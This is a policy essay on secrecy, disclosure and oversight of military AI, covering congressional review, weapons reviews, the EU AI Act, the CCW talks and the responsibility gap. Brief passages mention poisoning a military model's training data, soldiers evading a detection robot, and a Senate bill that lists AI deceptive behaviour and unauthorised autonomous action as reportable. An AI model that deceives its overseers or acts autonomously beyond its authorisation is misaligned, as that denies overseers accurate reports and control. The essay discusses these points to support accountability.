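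If an enemy knows that a military regularly retrains its model on images from social media, it can poison the training data by posting thousands of misleading pictures. The training data may also reveal how the military gathers intelligence, for example which phone network it has tapped.

These dangers threaten civilians as well as soldiers, so they are a stronger reason for secrecy than a government's wish to avoid embarrassment. But the advantage that secrecy protects can be short-lived. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes from Ukraine's experience that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as adversaries develop countermeasures.

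Keeping a model secret offers only partial protection, because an enemy can learn a lot by trial and error. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an exercise in which engineers spent several days training a robot to detect US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to approach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded without seeing its code.

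The case for secrecy is also weak for facts that the enemy already has. Iran knew on the first day that missiles had hit a school in Minab. By withholding the findings, the Pentagon mainly kept Americans from learning why. A 2009 executive order from President Obama forbade officials to classify information to hide violations of the law or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily tell when an official has done so.

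### What disclosure would cost

The table sorts information by roughly how much an enemy could gain from it, and suggests who should be able to see it.

| Information | What an enemy could gain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for using AI | Very little | Everyone |
| The types of system in use and their purposes | A little; suppliers often advertise them already | Everyone, in general terms |
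| Civilian deaths and their causes | Usually little, since people at the site know what happened | Everyone, after a short delay if operations are continuing |
| Average error rates | A little | Everyone |
| Error rates by terrain, weather or type of target | A guide to where and when to hide | Cleared legislators, auditors and testers |
| Model weights, training data and scoring thresholds | The means to evade, deceive or poison the system | Cleared testers and inspectors |
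| Current targets | A chance to move, hide or set a trap | The chain of command beforehand; inspectors afterwards |

Error rates appear twice because the level of detail makes a large difference. Imagine a system that misidentifies 1% of vehicles in clear weather and 16% in dust storms. If it does 80% of its work in clear weather and 20% in dust storms, its average error rate is 4%. Publishing the average would give voters a rough idea of the risk without helping an enemy much, but publishing the rate for dust storms would show the enemy when to move its vehicles. A legislator needs both figures, because a commander who relies on the system in a dust storm is taking a much greater risk than the average suggests.

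Publishing civilian-harm figures can put a military at a disadvantage. An army that admits a missile hit the wrong building may confirm that the intended target survived, or expose an ally's part in the operation. These are reasons to wait days or weeks, or to leave out a detail, but they rarely justify hiding for nine months whose missile it was.

Deeks proposes "radical transparency" about policy. She wants the military to explain why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will keep predictive algorithms within international law. The military might also describe how it tests data and trains users to avoid automation bias. Patel replies that such explanations could easily be boilerplate. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public, for instance, but she notes that it gives no guidance on what "appropriate" human judgement means or who decides. Publishing the average error rate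 and the number of harmful incidents alongside the policy would help readers judge whether the policy works.

### Overseers with security clearances

A closed committee hearing lets legislators question officials about weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. But members who find something wrong may be unable to tell voters. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry if they knew how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor.

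Cleared inspectors have more time than legislators and can work through individual files. They don't always need to understand the model. To look for mistakes like the one in Minab, they could take a random sample from a target list and compare each entry with recent images. If one entry in 50 were badly out of date, a sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one. If only one in 500 were, inspectors would have to check about 1,500 entries for a 95% chance of finding one. That is a lot of work, but a department with a large targeting staff could do it.

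Patel also wants to strengthen agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices, which have historically lacked the access and resources they need. She suggests that Congress set minimum staffing levels for these offices, tie their funding to the agency's spending on AI, and let their staff report directly to the committees that oversee the agency. She notes that chief AI officers must both promote AI and check that it is safe. Splitting these duties would remove the conflict of interest, but it might leave the safety staff out of important decisions.

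Deeks suggests an expert board, which might be modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). This five-member body can see classified information about counterterrorism programmes and publish its conclusions. In 2014 it reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had made little difference to investigations. Congress ended the collection the next year. PCLOB deserves some of the credit, although it began its review only after Snowden had revealed the programme.

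The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has also reviewed airport facial recognition, which uses AI, but Patel thinks a board for national security AI in general would need a much broader mission and far more resources. Such a board would also need protection from the president. Lawfare reported that Trump dismissed the PCLOB's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one Republican and too few members for a quorum.

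Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal. If presidents could dismiss members at will, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, sided with the government at an interim stage. It reasoned that shielding officials from the president can break the link between the people and the executive they elected. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when Hannah James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the courts to preserve the board's independence.

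The appeals court's argument is reasonable for officials who carry out the president's policies. It is less convincing for people whose job is to check whether those policies are legal, because voters can't judge a president on facts he has stopped anyone from reporting. Congress could partly avoid the problem by giving the work to the Government Accountability Office, which belongs to the legislative branch and whose head the president cannot dismiss, though the office would still need access to the Pentagon's files.

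Delayed declassification would eventually let more people check what had been kept secret. Congress already requires the government to review significant opinions of the surveillance court for release. The published versions are often partly redacted, but Patel says they have shown how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. She takes this as a sign that the government can release more about AI than people assume. Since a technical advantage may last only months, a law could require the Pentagon to review its test reports on each version of a model for release two years after retiring that version. The Pentagon would still need to withhold weaknesses that the replacement shares.

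In October 2026, the Pentagon started a pilot that uses AI to help manage sensitive information. In the memo behind it, the department blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" and said they were "endangering" its mission, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Software could speed up the review of old files, but if it learned from officials' past decisions, it could repeat their habit of keeping too much secret.

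### What happened to the 2024 inventories?

For a short time, US policy required agencies to keep lists that could have supported much of this oversight. President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules. It required every agency it covered to compile an annual inventory of its "high-impact" uses of AI, describing each use's purpose, benefits and risks, and how the agency managed those risks.

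The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced whether officials classified someone as a suspected terrorist in ways that could affect that person's safety. An American equivalent of Lavender should therefore have been on the list. Maven probably belonged there too, because a general definition covered AI used as a principal basis for decisions with significant risks to safety or human rights. Autonomous weapons came under Directive 3000.09 instead. The inventories could have covered much of the software that Congress's reporting laws miss.

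Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. If a supplier withheld the training data, the agency had to get a description of where the data came from and document how it would measure errors. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical operations.

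The inventories went to the president's national security adviser, and the framework made no provision for publishing them. It did require agencies to publish the number of waivers, any categories they had added to the framework's lists of prohibited or high-impact AI, and as much of the oversight officials' annual reports as secrecy allowed. Patel suggested that agencies also publish unclassified summaries of the inventories, as the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already do for some of their AI systems. An entry might say that a program ranks possible targets from satellite images, that every regional command uses it and that testers last examined it in March. A legislator who read this would know which test report to request, and an enemy would gain little from it.

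In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The new memorandum doesn't mention an inventory of high-impact uses. It ordered officials to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, with "reporting requirements", by 3 September. A classified annex was due the same day. The policy was supposed to follow the rules for other federal AI where appropriate. Those rules require inventories, so the inventories could return in some form, but no public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December.

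The inventories therefore have no basis in any current policy that the public can read. Agencies may still be compiling them, but outsiders cannot tell.

Commentators disagree about how much the new memorandum changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing comparable replaces the 2024 framework. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. He points out that both presidents made commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, though he questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the administration's approach as more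 cautious than before.

The principles are similar, as Horowitz says, but an auditor can do much more with an inventory than with a principle. In the same article, his co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, recommends that Congress write the main safeguards into law. NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months, which supports his advice.

### A law modelled on covert action

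*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposed such a law two years before Deeks's book appeared. A covert action is an operation in which the US government hides its role. Before one begins, the president must find that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy goals and important to national security, and must normally inform selected members of Congress.

Deeks would require a similar decision for high-risk AI. Before anyone used such a tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" that briefly described it and named the agencies allowed to use it. The president would have to conclude that the tool was necessary to promote national security, that using it would be lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The government would tell congressional committees about the decision soon afterwards and keep them "fully and currently informed",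 including about significant failures and changes in use. If signing these determinations took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign instead.

Deeks's examples of high-risk tools include those that could start an armed conflict or use force autonomously, and those that lead directly to decisions to detain people. Maven, which recommends targets to a person, doesn't clearly fit either description. But she also says the law should focus on tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, which would cover Maven if Congress used that wording.

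According to Patel's summary of her book, Deeks also proposes that Congress prohibit AI in nuclear command and control, and that it be notified of certain decisions about AI, much as it is when a president sends troops into hostilities. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she recommends a joint House and Senate committee on AI, with permanent staff who could serve as an in-house think tank. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she prefers procedural rules partly because people find it easier to agree on them than on what AI should be allowed to do.

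Signing a document makes it harder for a president to deny knowing about a tool, but the president can still withhold the signed document. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding that approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Legislators learned about the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress has since tightened the law, and Deeks acknowledges that getting to the current version took scandals and several attempts.

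Patel's main objection is that notification laws are written for distinct events, such as a raid or the arrival of troops. A decision-support system may run continuously and contribute to thousands of decisions. At the reported pace of the war with Iran, a notice for each target would mean about 340 a day, and nobody would read them. If Congress received only one notice, when Maven entered service, members would not learn how its use later changed.

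Congress could require the military to report certain events in the life of an AI system instead of individual decisions. The military might have to report when it first used a system to recommend targets, sent it to a new region, replaced its model or found that its error rate had passed an agreed limit. It could also send monthly totals, including how many recommendations analysts accepted and how long analysts usually took to review them. S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, shows how legislators might define some of these events. It lists deceptive behaviour and unauthorised autonomous action among the kinds of "materially concerning model behavior" by AI systems.

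Deeks's duty to report significant failures and changes partly answers Patel. But somebody has to notice a failure before they can report it, so the duty would work much better if the military also had staff to investigate civilian harm.

Patel also asks whether legislators could evaluate what they received. They might need an inventory, case studies or even simulations, and their staff might lack the expertise to use them. The joint committee that Deeks proposes could help, because its staff could learn to interpret the same reports year after year. Congress had something similar in the Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995. But a new committee could have trouble getting files from the armed services committees or the Pentagon, so Congress would have to define the committee's access to secrets when creating it.

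### What suppliers keep secret

Suppliers also have commercial secrets, which they may keep even from a military customer. Deeks notes that the public usually doesn't know what is in the government's contracts, and that the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors.

Governments can use procurement to demand more from suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin explain that a contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. It can require the supplier to share the documents needed for a legal review, and to support further reviews as the system changes. Such terms are much harder to add later, when the military already depends on the product and the supplier has less reason to agree.

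Goussac and Boulanin also warn governments not to accept suppliers' assurances without testing them. A ministry can employ its own specialists or pay a trusted outside evaluator, who would need to repeat the tests after major updates. Goussac and Boulanin advise states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and required documents and tests. Outsiders would then know the standard but would still need an auditor to tell them whether a system had met it.

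An auditor investigating a strike would benefit from more specific terms. The supplier could have to:

- keep every version of the model that the military used, with a record of what changed and when
- hand over its test results, including the conditions in which the system performed badly
- preserve the logs and make them readable without the company's own software
- allow cleared inspectors to rerun the system on the original data.

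The Trump administration's NSPM-11 already directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The directive is meant to stop companies from interfering with operations, but to enforce it, agencies would also have to know about every material update. Investigators could use records of those updates to work out which version was running on the day of a strike.

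Agencies would hold the records, and the memorandum doesn't give Congress or independent auditors a right to see them. If an agency wants to keep working with a company that repeatedly breaks the policy, the agency's head must report the exception to two of the president's aides. A contract can remove a supplier's excuse for withholding information from the Pentagon, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the Pentagon share it with anyone else.

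## What does international law require states to disclose about military AI?

Domestic law decides most of what a government tells its legislature, but international law also applies to every armed force that uses AI. States must check whether new weapons are lawful, take precautions before an attack and investigate suspected war crimes, but the law of war rarely requires them to publish the results. A government can therefore obey a rule while its citizens, and the families of people it has killed, have no way to confirm it.

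### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous drone might ask whether it can distinguish a tank from a bus where the air force expects to use it, and whether operators can limit its effects. The review assesses the weapon's normal use, so a favourable result does not make any particular strike lawful.

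Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but not to publish the reviews or show them to other states. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that states need not disclose their findings. However, Article 84 requires parties to share with one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol, which arguably include their review procedures.

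States also have practical reasons for secrecy. A thorough review lists a weapon's weak points, contains confidential legal advice and may rely on a supplier's data. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and it has occasionally released the results. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, a US military legal journal, printed a review of a combat shotgun. An enemy could learn little from that review, but a review of an AI weapon would contain the test results that militaries most want to protect.

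An AI model also changes far more often than a shotgun. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), calls on states to repeat the legal review after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Without a public record of reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the version in use is the one the lawyers approved.

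It is unclear whether Article 36 applies to decision-support systems. Software that ranks buildings is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it might be a "means" of warfare if an attack depends on it. Generating thousands of targets and checking each for 20 seconds also looks quite like a "method" of warfare. However, if everything that informs an attack needed a review, lawyers would also have to examine maps and spreadsheets.

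The experts' latest definition of a lethal autonomous weapon could widen the scope of weapons reviews. The wording they adopted in September covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The older wording would have excluded the station because the battery can fire without its data. Under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed into a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon. States could then have to review it under Article 36, though Sari doubts that they clearly intended this.

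Even a broad reading would have limited effect on a program such as Maven, which would probably pass review because almost any targeting software can be used lawfully by someone who checks its output. The conditions set by a review would be more useful than its result. For instance, a review might require analysts to confirm the age of every image. A government could publish those conditions, along with the date and the software version, without revealing how to defeat the system.

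Many states with advanced armed forces, including the United States, Israel, Turkey and India, are outside the protocol and so have no treaty duty to conduct these reviews. On the last day of the September talks, Turkey's delegate said that each state would conduct the reviews in line with its own obligations, and that nothing in the text required anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

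### Investigations and what victims may learn

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which nearly every state has joined, require governments to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected persons, and to try them or hand them over to another state that will. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, states have a broader duty to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces or on their territory and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects.

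Neither version requires states to publish what the investigators find. A trial may bring evidence into open court, but many inquiries end without one.

Errors involving AI may not lead to a criminal inquiry. War crimes generally require intent, or on some views recklessness. An officer who attacks a school after honestly relying on a database that lists it as a naval building has probably not committed one, although the state may still have broken its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Investigators who look only for crimes could close the case once they learn that nobody meant to hit a school, without asking why the record was wrong. The 2019 guidelines from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy recommend that states also examine violations that are not crimes, but the guidelines are not binding.

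Human rights law gives families stronger rights. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state whose forces kill someone may have to investigate effectively, allow some public scrutiny and involve the next of kin as far as their legitimate interests require. Abdul Hanan, whose two sons died in the 2009 air strike near Kunduz, argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had failed to do this. In 2021 the court agreed to examine the complaint even though the strike took place in Afghanistan. It found the investigation adequate, partly because the Bundestag's committee of inquiry had ensured a high level of public scrutiny.

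Families in Minab cannot take the United States to that court. The United States has joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its territory. The UN mission that counted the dead can publish its findings but cannot compel the Pentagon to release its own.

In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on remedies for victims of serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. They recommend that states give victims access to relevant information and, as part of reparation, publicly disclose the truth where this would not cause further harm. The principles are not binding, so a victim's family could cite them but probably could not enforce them.

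The experts' December draft would not have changed this. It would have required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations. A military could meet that standard by sending a report up its own chain of command.

### What the European AI laws leave out

Europe has two binding instruments on AI with substantial transparency rules, and both largely exclude the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires many providers of high-risk systems to register them in a database, design them to keep logs and report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 2(3) contains three exclusions:

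- The act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever type of organisation carries out the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This also holds whether the organisation involved is public or private.
- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

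The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems supplied or used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force must comply with the act, but a company that builds a targeting system only for the army need not. If the police later use the army's system to look for suspects, even temporarily, the act covers that use, according to its introductory recitals. The public might therefore learn more about a program once the police use it, though the act keeps law enforcement registrations in a non-public part of the EU database.

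The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence entirely, much as the organisation's 1949 statute does for its work in general.

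These exclusions remove the duties in the AI laws, but other laws still apply. The European human rights court could review whether a member state properly investigated a strike that involved AI, as it reviewed the investigation of the Kunduz strike. But that review would normally come years later and only after somebody had died, whereas the AI Act requires registration before a system is used.

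### Voluntary commitments

Governments have promised more in political texts than in treaties. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a set of non-binding guidelines that 32 states had endorsed by 1 November 2023, according to a 2023 Lieber Institute paper of the same name. The 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, reports that the total soon reached 47 and that the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its scope is therefore wider than that of the talks on autonomous weapons.

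The version of the declaration launched in February 2023, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, says states should "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for responsible use. The final text, from later that year, keeps "adopt" and "implement" but drops "publish". It also calls for transparency only towards "relevant defense personnel", which excludes legislators, courts and victims.

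The declaration's one promise to the public is that endorsing states will announce their commitment and "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The declaration sets no deadline or format, and each government decides what is appropriate. Under this clause, a state could publish its test standards and incident totals, or only a one-page statement of principles.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a second series of texts. The table lists them with the declaration and the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. None of these texts is legally binding.

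| Text | What it provides on information | Positions of major powers |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate information" for the public; audits by defence personnel | Led by the United States; China and Russia did not endorse it |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | An invitation to write national strategies and principles | The United States and China endorsed it; the hosts had not invited Russia |
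| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Exchange of good practices and lessons learned | The United States endorsed it; China did not |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | States' views on military AI, for a report by the Secretary-General | Russia voted against it |
| REAIM outcome document, A Coruña, 2026 | Sharing of information on national oversight, where consistent with national security | The United States and China declined to endorse it |

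The Seoul text comes closest to a commitment on technical explanation. It states that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. As in the declaration, the explanation goes to people who work for the military.

Support for the summit texts fell sharply in 2026. About 60 states had backed each of the first two, but Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the third. The exchange may still be useful to the countries that signed, but it will not include the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI industries.

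It is also hard to tell whether governments keep these promises. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases of military AI apply their commitments to those purchases. They recommend making procurement an explicit subject of international talks, so that governments can compare what they demand from suppliers. A ministry could then learn, for example, which test results its allies require before they sign a contract.

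### The talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW talks seemed the best chance of turning some of these promises into law. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly encouraged them, and in resolution 80/57 it called on the treaty's members to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

By the summer of 2026, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had a draft that included technical requirements for autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons function. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but it also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

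Diplomats removed some of this at the last moment. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively during the final 15 hours and deleted a requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. *US and Russia Reportedly Weakened Safety Clauses* (Tan, 2026), which relays the same report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they also removed references to ethics and to human review of AI-identified targets. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller ones struggled to keep up. The session was closed to civil society observers, and the UN's cameras were off.

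China competes with both countries, so Xinhua had an interest in giving the story prominence, and the original report relied partly on anonymous sources. But Austria said something similar on the record a few days later. Its delegate, who named no country, regretted that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The press accounts do not mention what happened to the words on traceability and explainability.

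The experts adopted the reduced text by consensus on 4 September, and the treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft decision was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

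Løvold describes Russia's objections in more detail than America's, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both. Løvold edits a newsletter that favours new rules, and he regards the decision as a failure. Britain and others had argued for keeping the work in the CCW because the militarily important states take part. This is a fair point, but those states can also block any result under its consensus rule.

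Even a protocol based on the fuller December draft would have given the public very little information. On legal reviews, the draft encouraged only the "voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It contained no duty to publish reviews, error rates or incident reports. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a campaign statement from March, urged governments to make the section on reviews and testing legally binding. That would have strengthened the duties to review and test, but each government would still have decided what to publish.

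### Could states show one another how they test?

States can exchange information without a treaty on weapons. Australia has held expert meetings on how to review autonomous weapons and presented a paper on them to the CCW, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Marijan cites a proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for states to share information on how they test and evaluate military AI. This would be a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of conflict by making each side's behaviour easier to predict. For example, a government might tell a rival that it tests each update in heavy rain and under jamming, and that a named office must approve it, without disclosing its test scores. The rival could not verify the claim, but it could ask questions, and each side might worry a little less that the other would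 rush a dangerous system into use.

Arms control offers precedents for required disclosure. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces twice a year and could carry out up to 18 inspections annually. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty must report their exports and imports of conventional arms each year, though they can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Their standing working group on reporting produced the treaty's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). Marijan observes that states disclose arms transfers inconsistently, so even a binding duty produces an incomplete record.

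Nuclear missiles are easier to declare than software because inspectors can count launchers, and satellites can check the total, without revealing how to stop a missile in flight. AI has no obvious equivalent, since two drones that look identical may run different models, and an engineer can change either model overnight. A count of AI weapons would therefore mean little, and an inspection good enough to verify their behaviour might expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. This makes it more promising for states to exchange information about procedures and incidents than about capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union took that approach in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how warships behaved near one another but did not limit their number.

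States can also disclose information to each other without disclosing it to the public. New START restricted the release of the detailed data, although the United States published totals. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty can choose to make their annual reports available only to other members. An exchange on military AI could work the same way, giving China information about American testing that the American public could not see. It might still reduce the risk of war, but it would not improve domestic accountability unless legislatures also received the information.

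Marijan attributes major powers' resistance partly to the widespread belief that AI will be central to future power, and to the rivalry between the United States and China. The leading states have the most to lose from sharing what they know. Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. But if states need not describe their methods, other governments cannot judge whether the control exists. Turkey's concern about source code is weaker than it looks, because governments can describe how they review a weapon without handing over its code.

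Powerful states sometimes promote transparency when it suits them. Marijan cites research suggesting that they use it to gain influence and to draw less open governments into exchanging information. This may help explain why the United States led the 2023 declaration. Smaller states have other incentives, since they can gain a say in the rules and learn about systems they could not build themselves.

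After the November conference, Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to act outside the CCW. A group of mostly small and medium-sized states did this in 1997, when they agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines after the CCW had produced only restrictions. Article 7 of that treaty requires each member to report every year on its stockpiles, mined areas and progress in destroying mines, and the United Nations puts the reports online. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar duty to report reviews, incidents and civilian deaths. It would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have all stayed out of the mine treaty.

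## Can explaining the machine take the place of political accountability?

Many proposals for governing military AI assume that people can assign responsibility for a bad strike once they know why the machine acted. If that were right, a good explanation could replace much of the political argument, or would at least have to come before it. One way to test the assumption is to imagine a system that engineers could explain perfectly, to see whether an explanation is enough to assign responsibility, and then a system that nobody could explain, to see whether one is necessary.

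### The responsibility gap

The case for putting explanation first begins with the idea that it seems unfair to blame people for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual largely settles who meets these conditions, because it describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the operator. A man who uses a candle properly and burns his house down is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

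Machines that learn make this harder. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records what the ground it has crossed looked like and how difficult each stretch was, then uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He expected the gap to widen because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and because he thought people would not give such systems up.

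Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns. The more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes choices that his commander does not control but is too young to answer for them. He believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

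Sparrow also worries about software that only advises. He asks whether a fighter pilot who relies on icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe is still responsible if the labels are wrong.

If a responsibility gap opens because nobody understood what the machine would do, then understanding the machine should close it. On this view, explanation must come first, and anyone who demands a resignation before the engineers have finished their analysis is looking for a scapegoat. This view has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible.

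However, neither philosopher gives the claim much support. Sparrow himself suggests possible reasons for the bombing, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He still finds nobody to blame, because a commander does not gain control over a decision by understanding it afterwards. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery, whose users take responsibility for the risk that a shell will miss its target.

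Matthias makes similar concessions in his footnotes. The maker of a learning lift, he says, might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. When doctors use a diagnostic program with known errors, society as a whole has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. People make these decisions before the machine does anything, and they can give their reasons without knowing how it reached a particular result. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Better explanations of software would do little to solve that problem.

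### If the explanation were perfect

Suppose a targeting system wrongly recommends striking a warehouse where families are sheltering, and an air force bombs it. By the next morning, engineers have a complete and correct explanation that any legislator can understand, tracing the warehouse's score back through every layer of the network to the training images that produced it. Shapley values explain far less than this. The legislators now know exactly why the warehouse scored highly, but they still have many questions to ask.

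The engineers don't know why the defence ministry bought this system, and they cannot find out by examining the network. The price, a promised delivery date or pressure from an ally may have led the ministry to reject a slower system that made fewer mistakes.

The legislators also do not know who accepted the error rate. If tests had shown that 2% of recommendations were wrong, and the air force planned to use the system for 5,000 targets, planners could expect about 100 wrong recommendations. If analysts caught half of them, the other 50 would lead to strikes. Even if engineers could fully explain each of those 50 errors, the legislators would still not know why anyone thought 50 was acceptable, or whether the minister had ever seen the number.

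In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed argues that the speed of AI-assisted war is also a political choice, although people often describe it as an inevitable result of technology. She suggests compulsory delays for especially risky decisions and independent teams that challenge recommendations before anyone acts on them. If the analysts who checked the warehouse had four minutes because headquarters wanted 300 targets a day, a commander or minister should be able to explain that demand.

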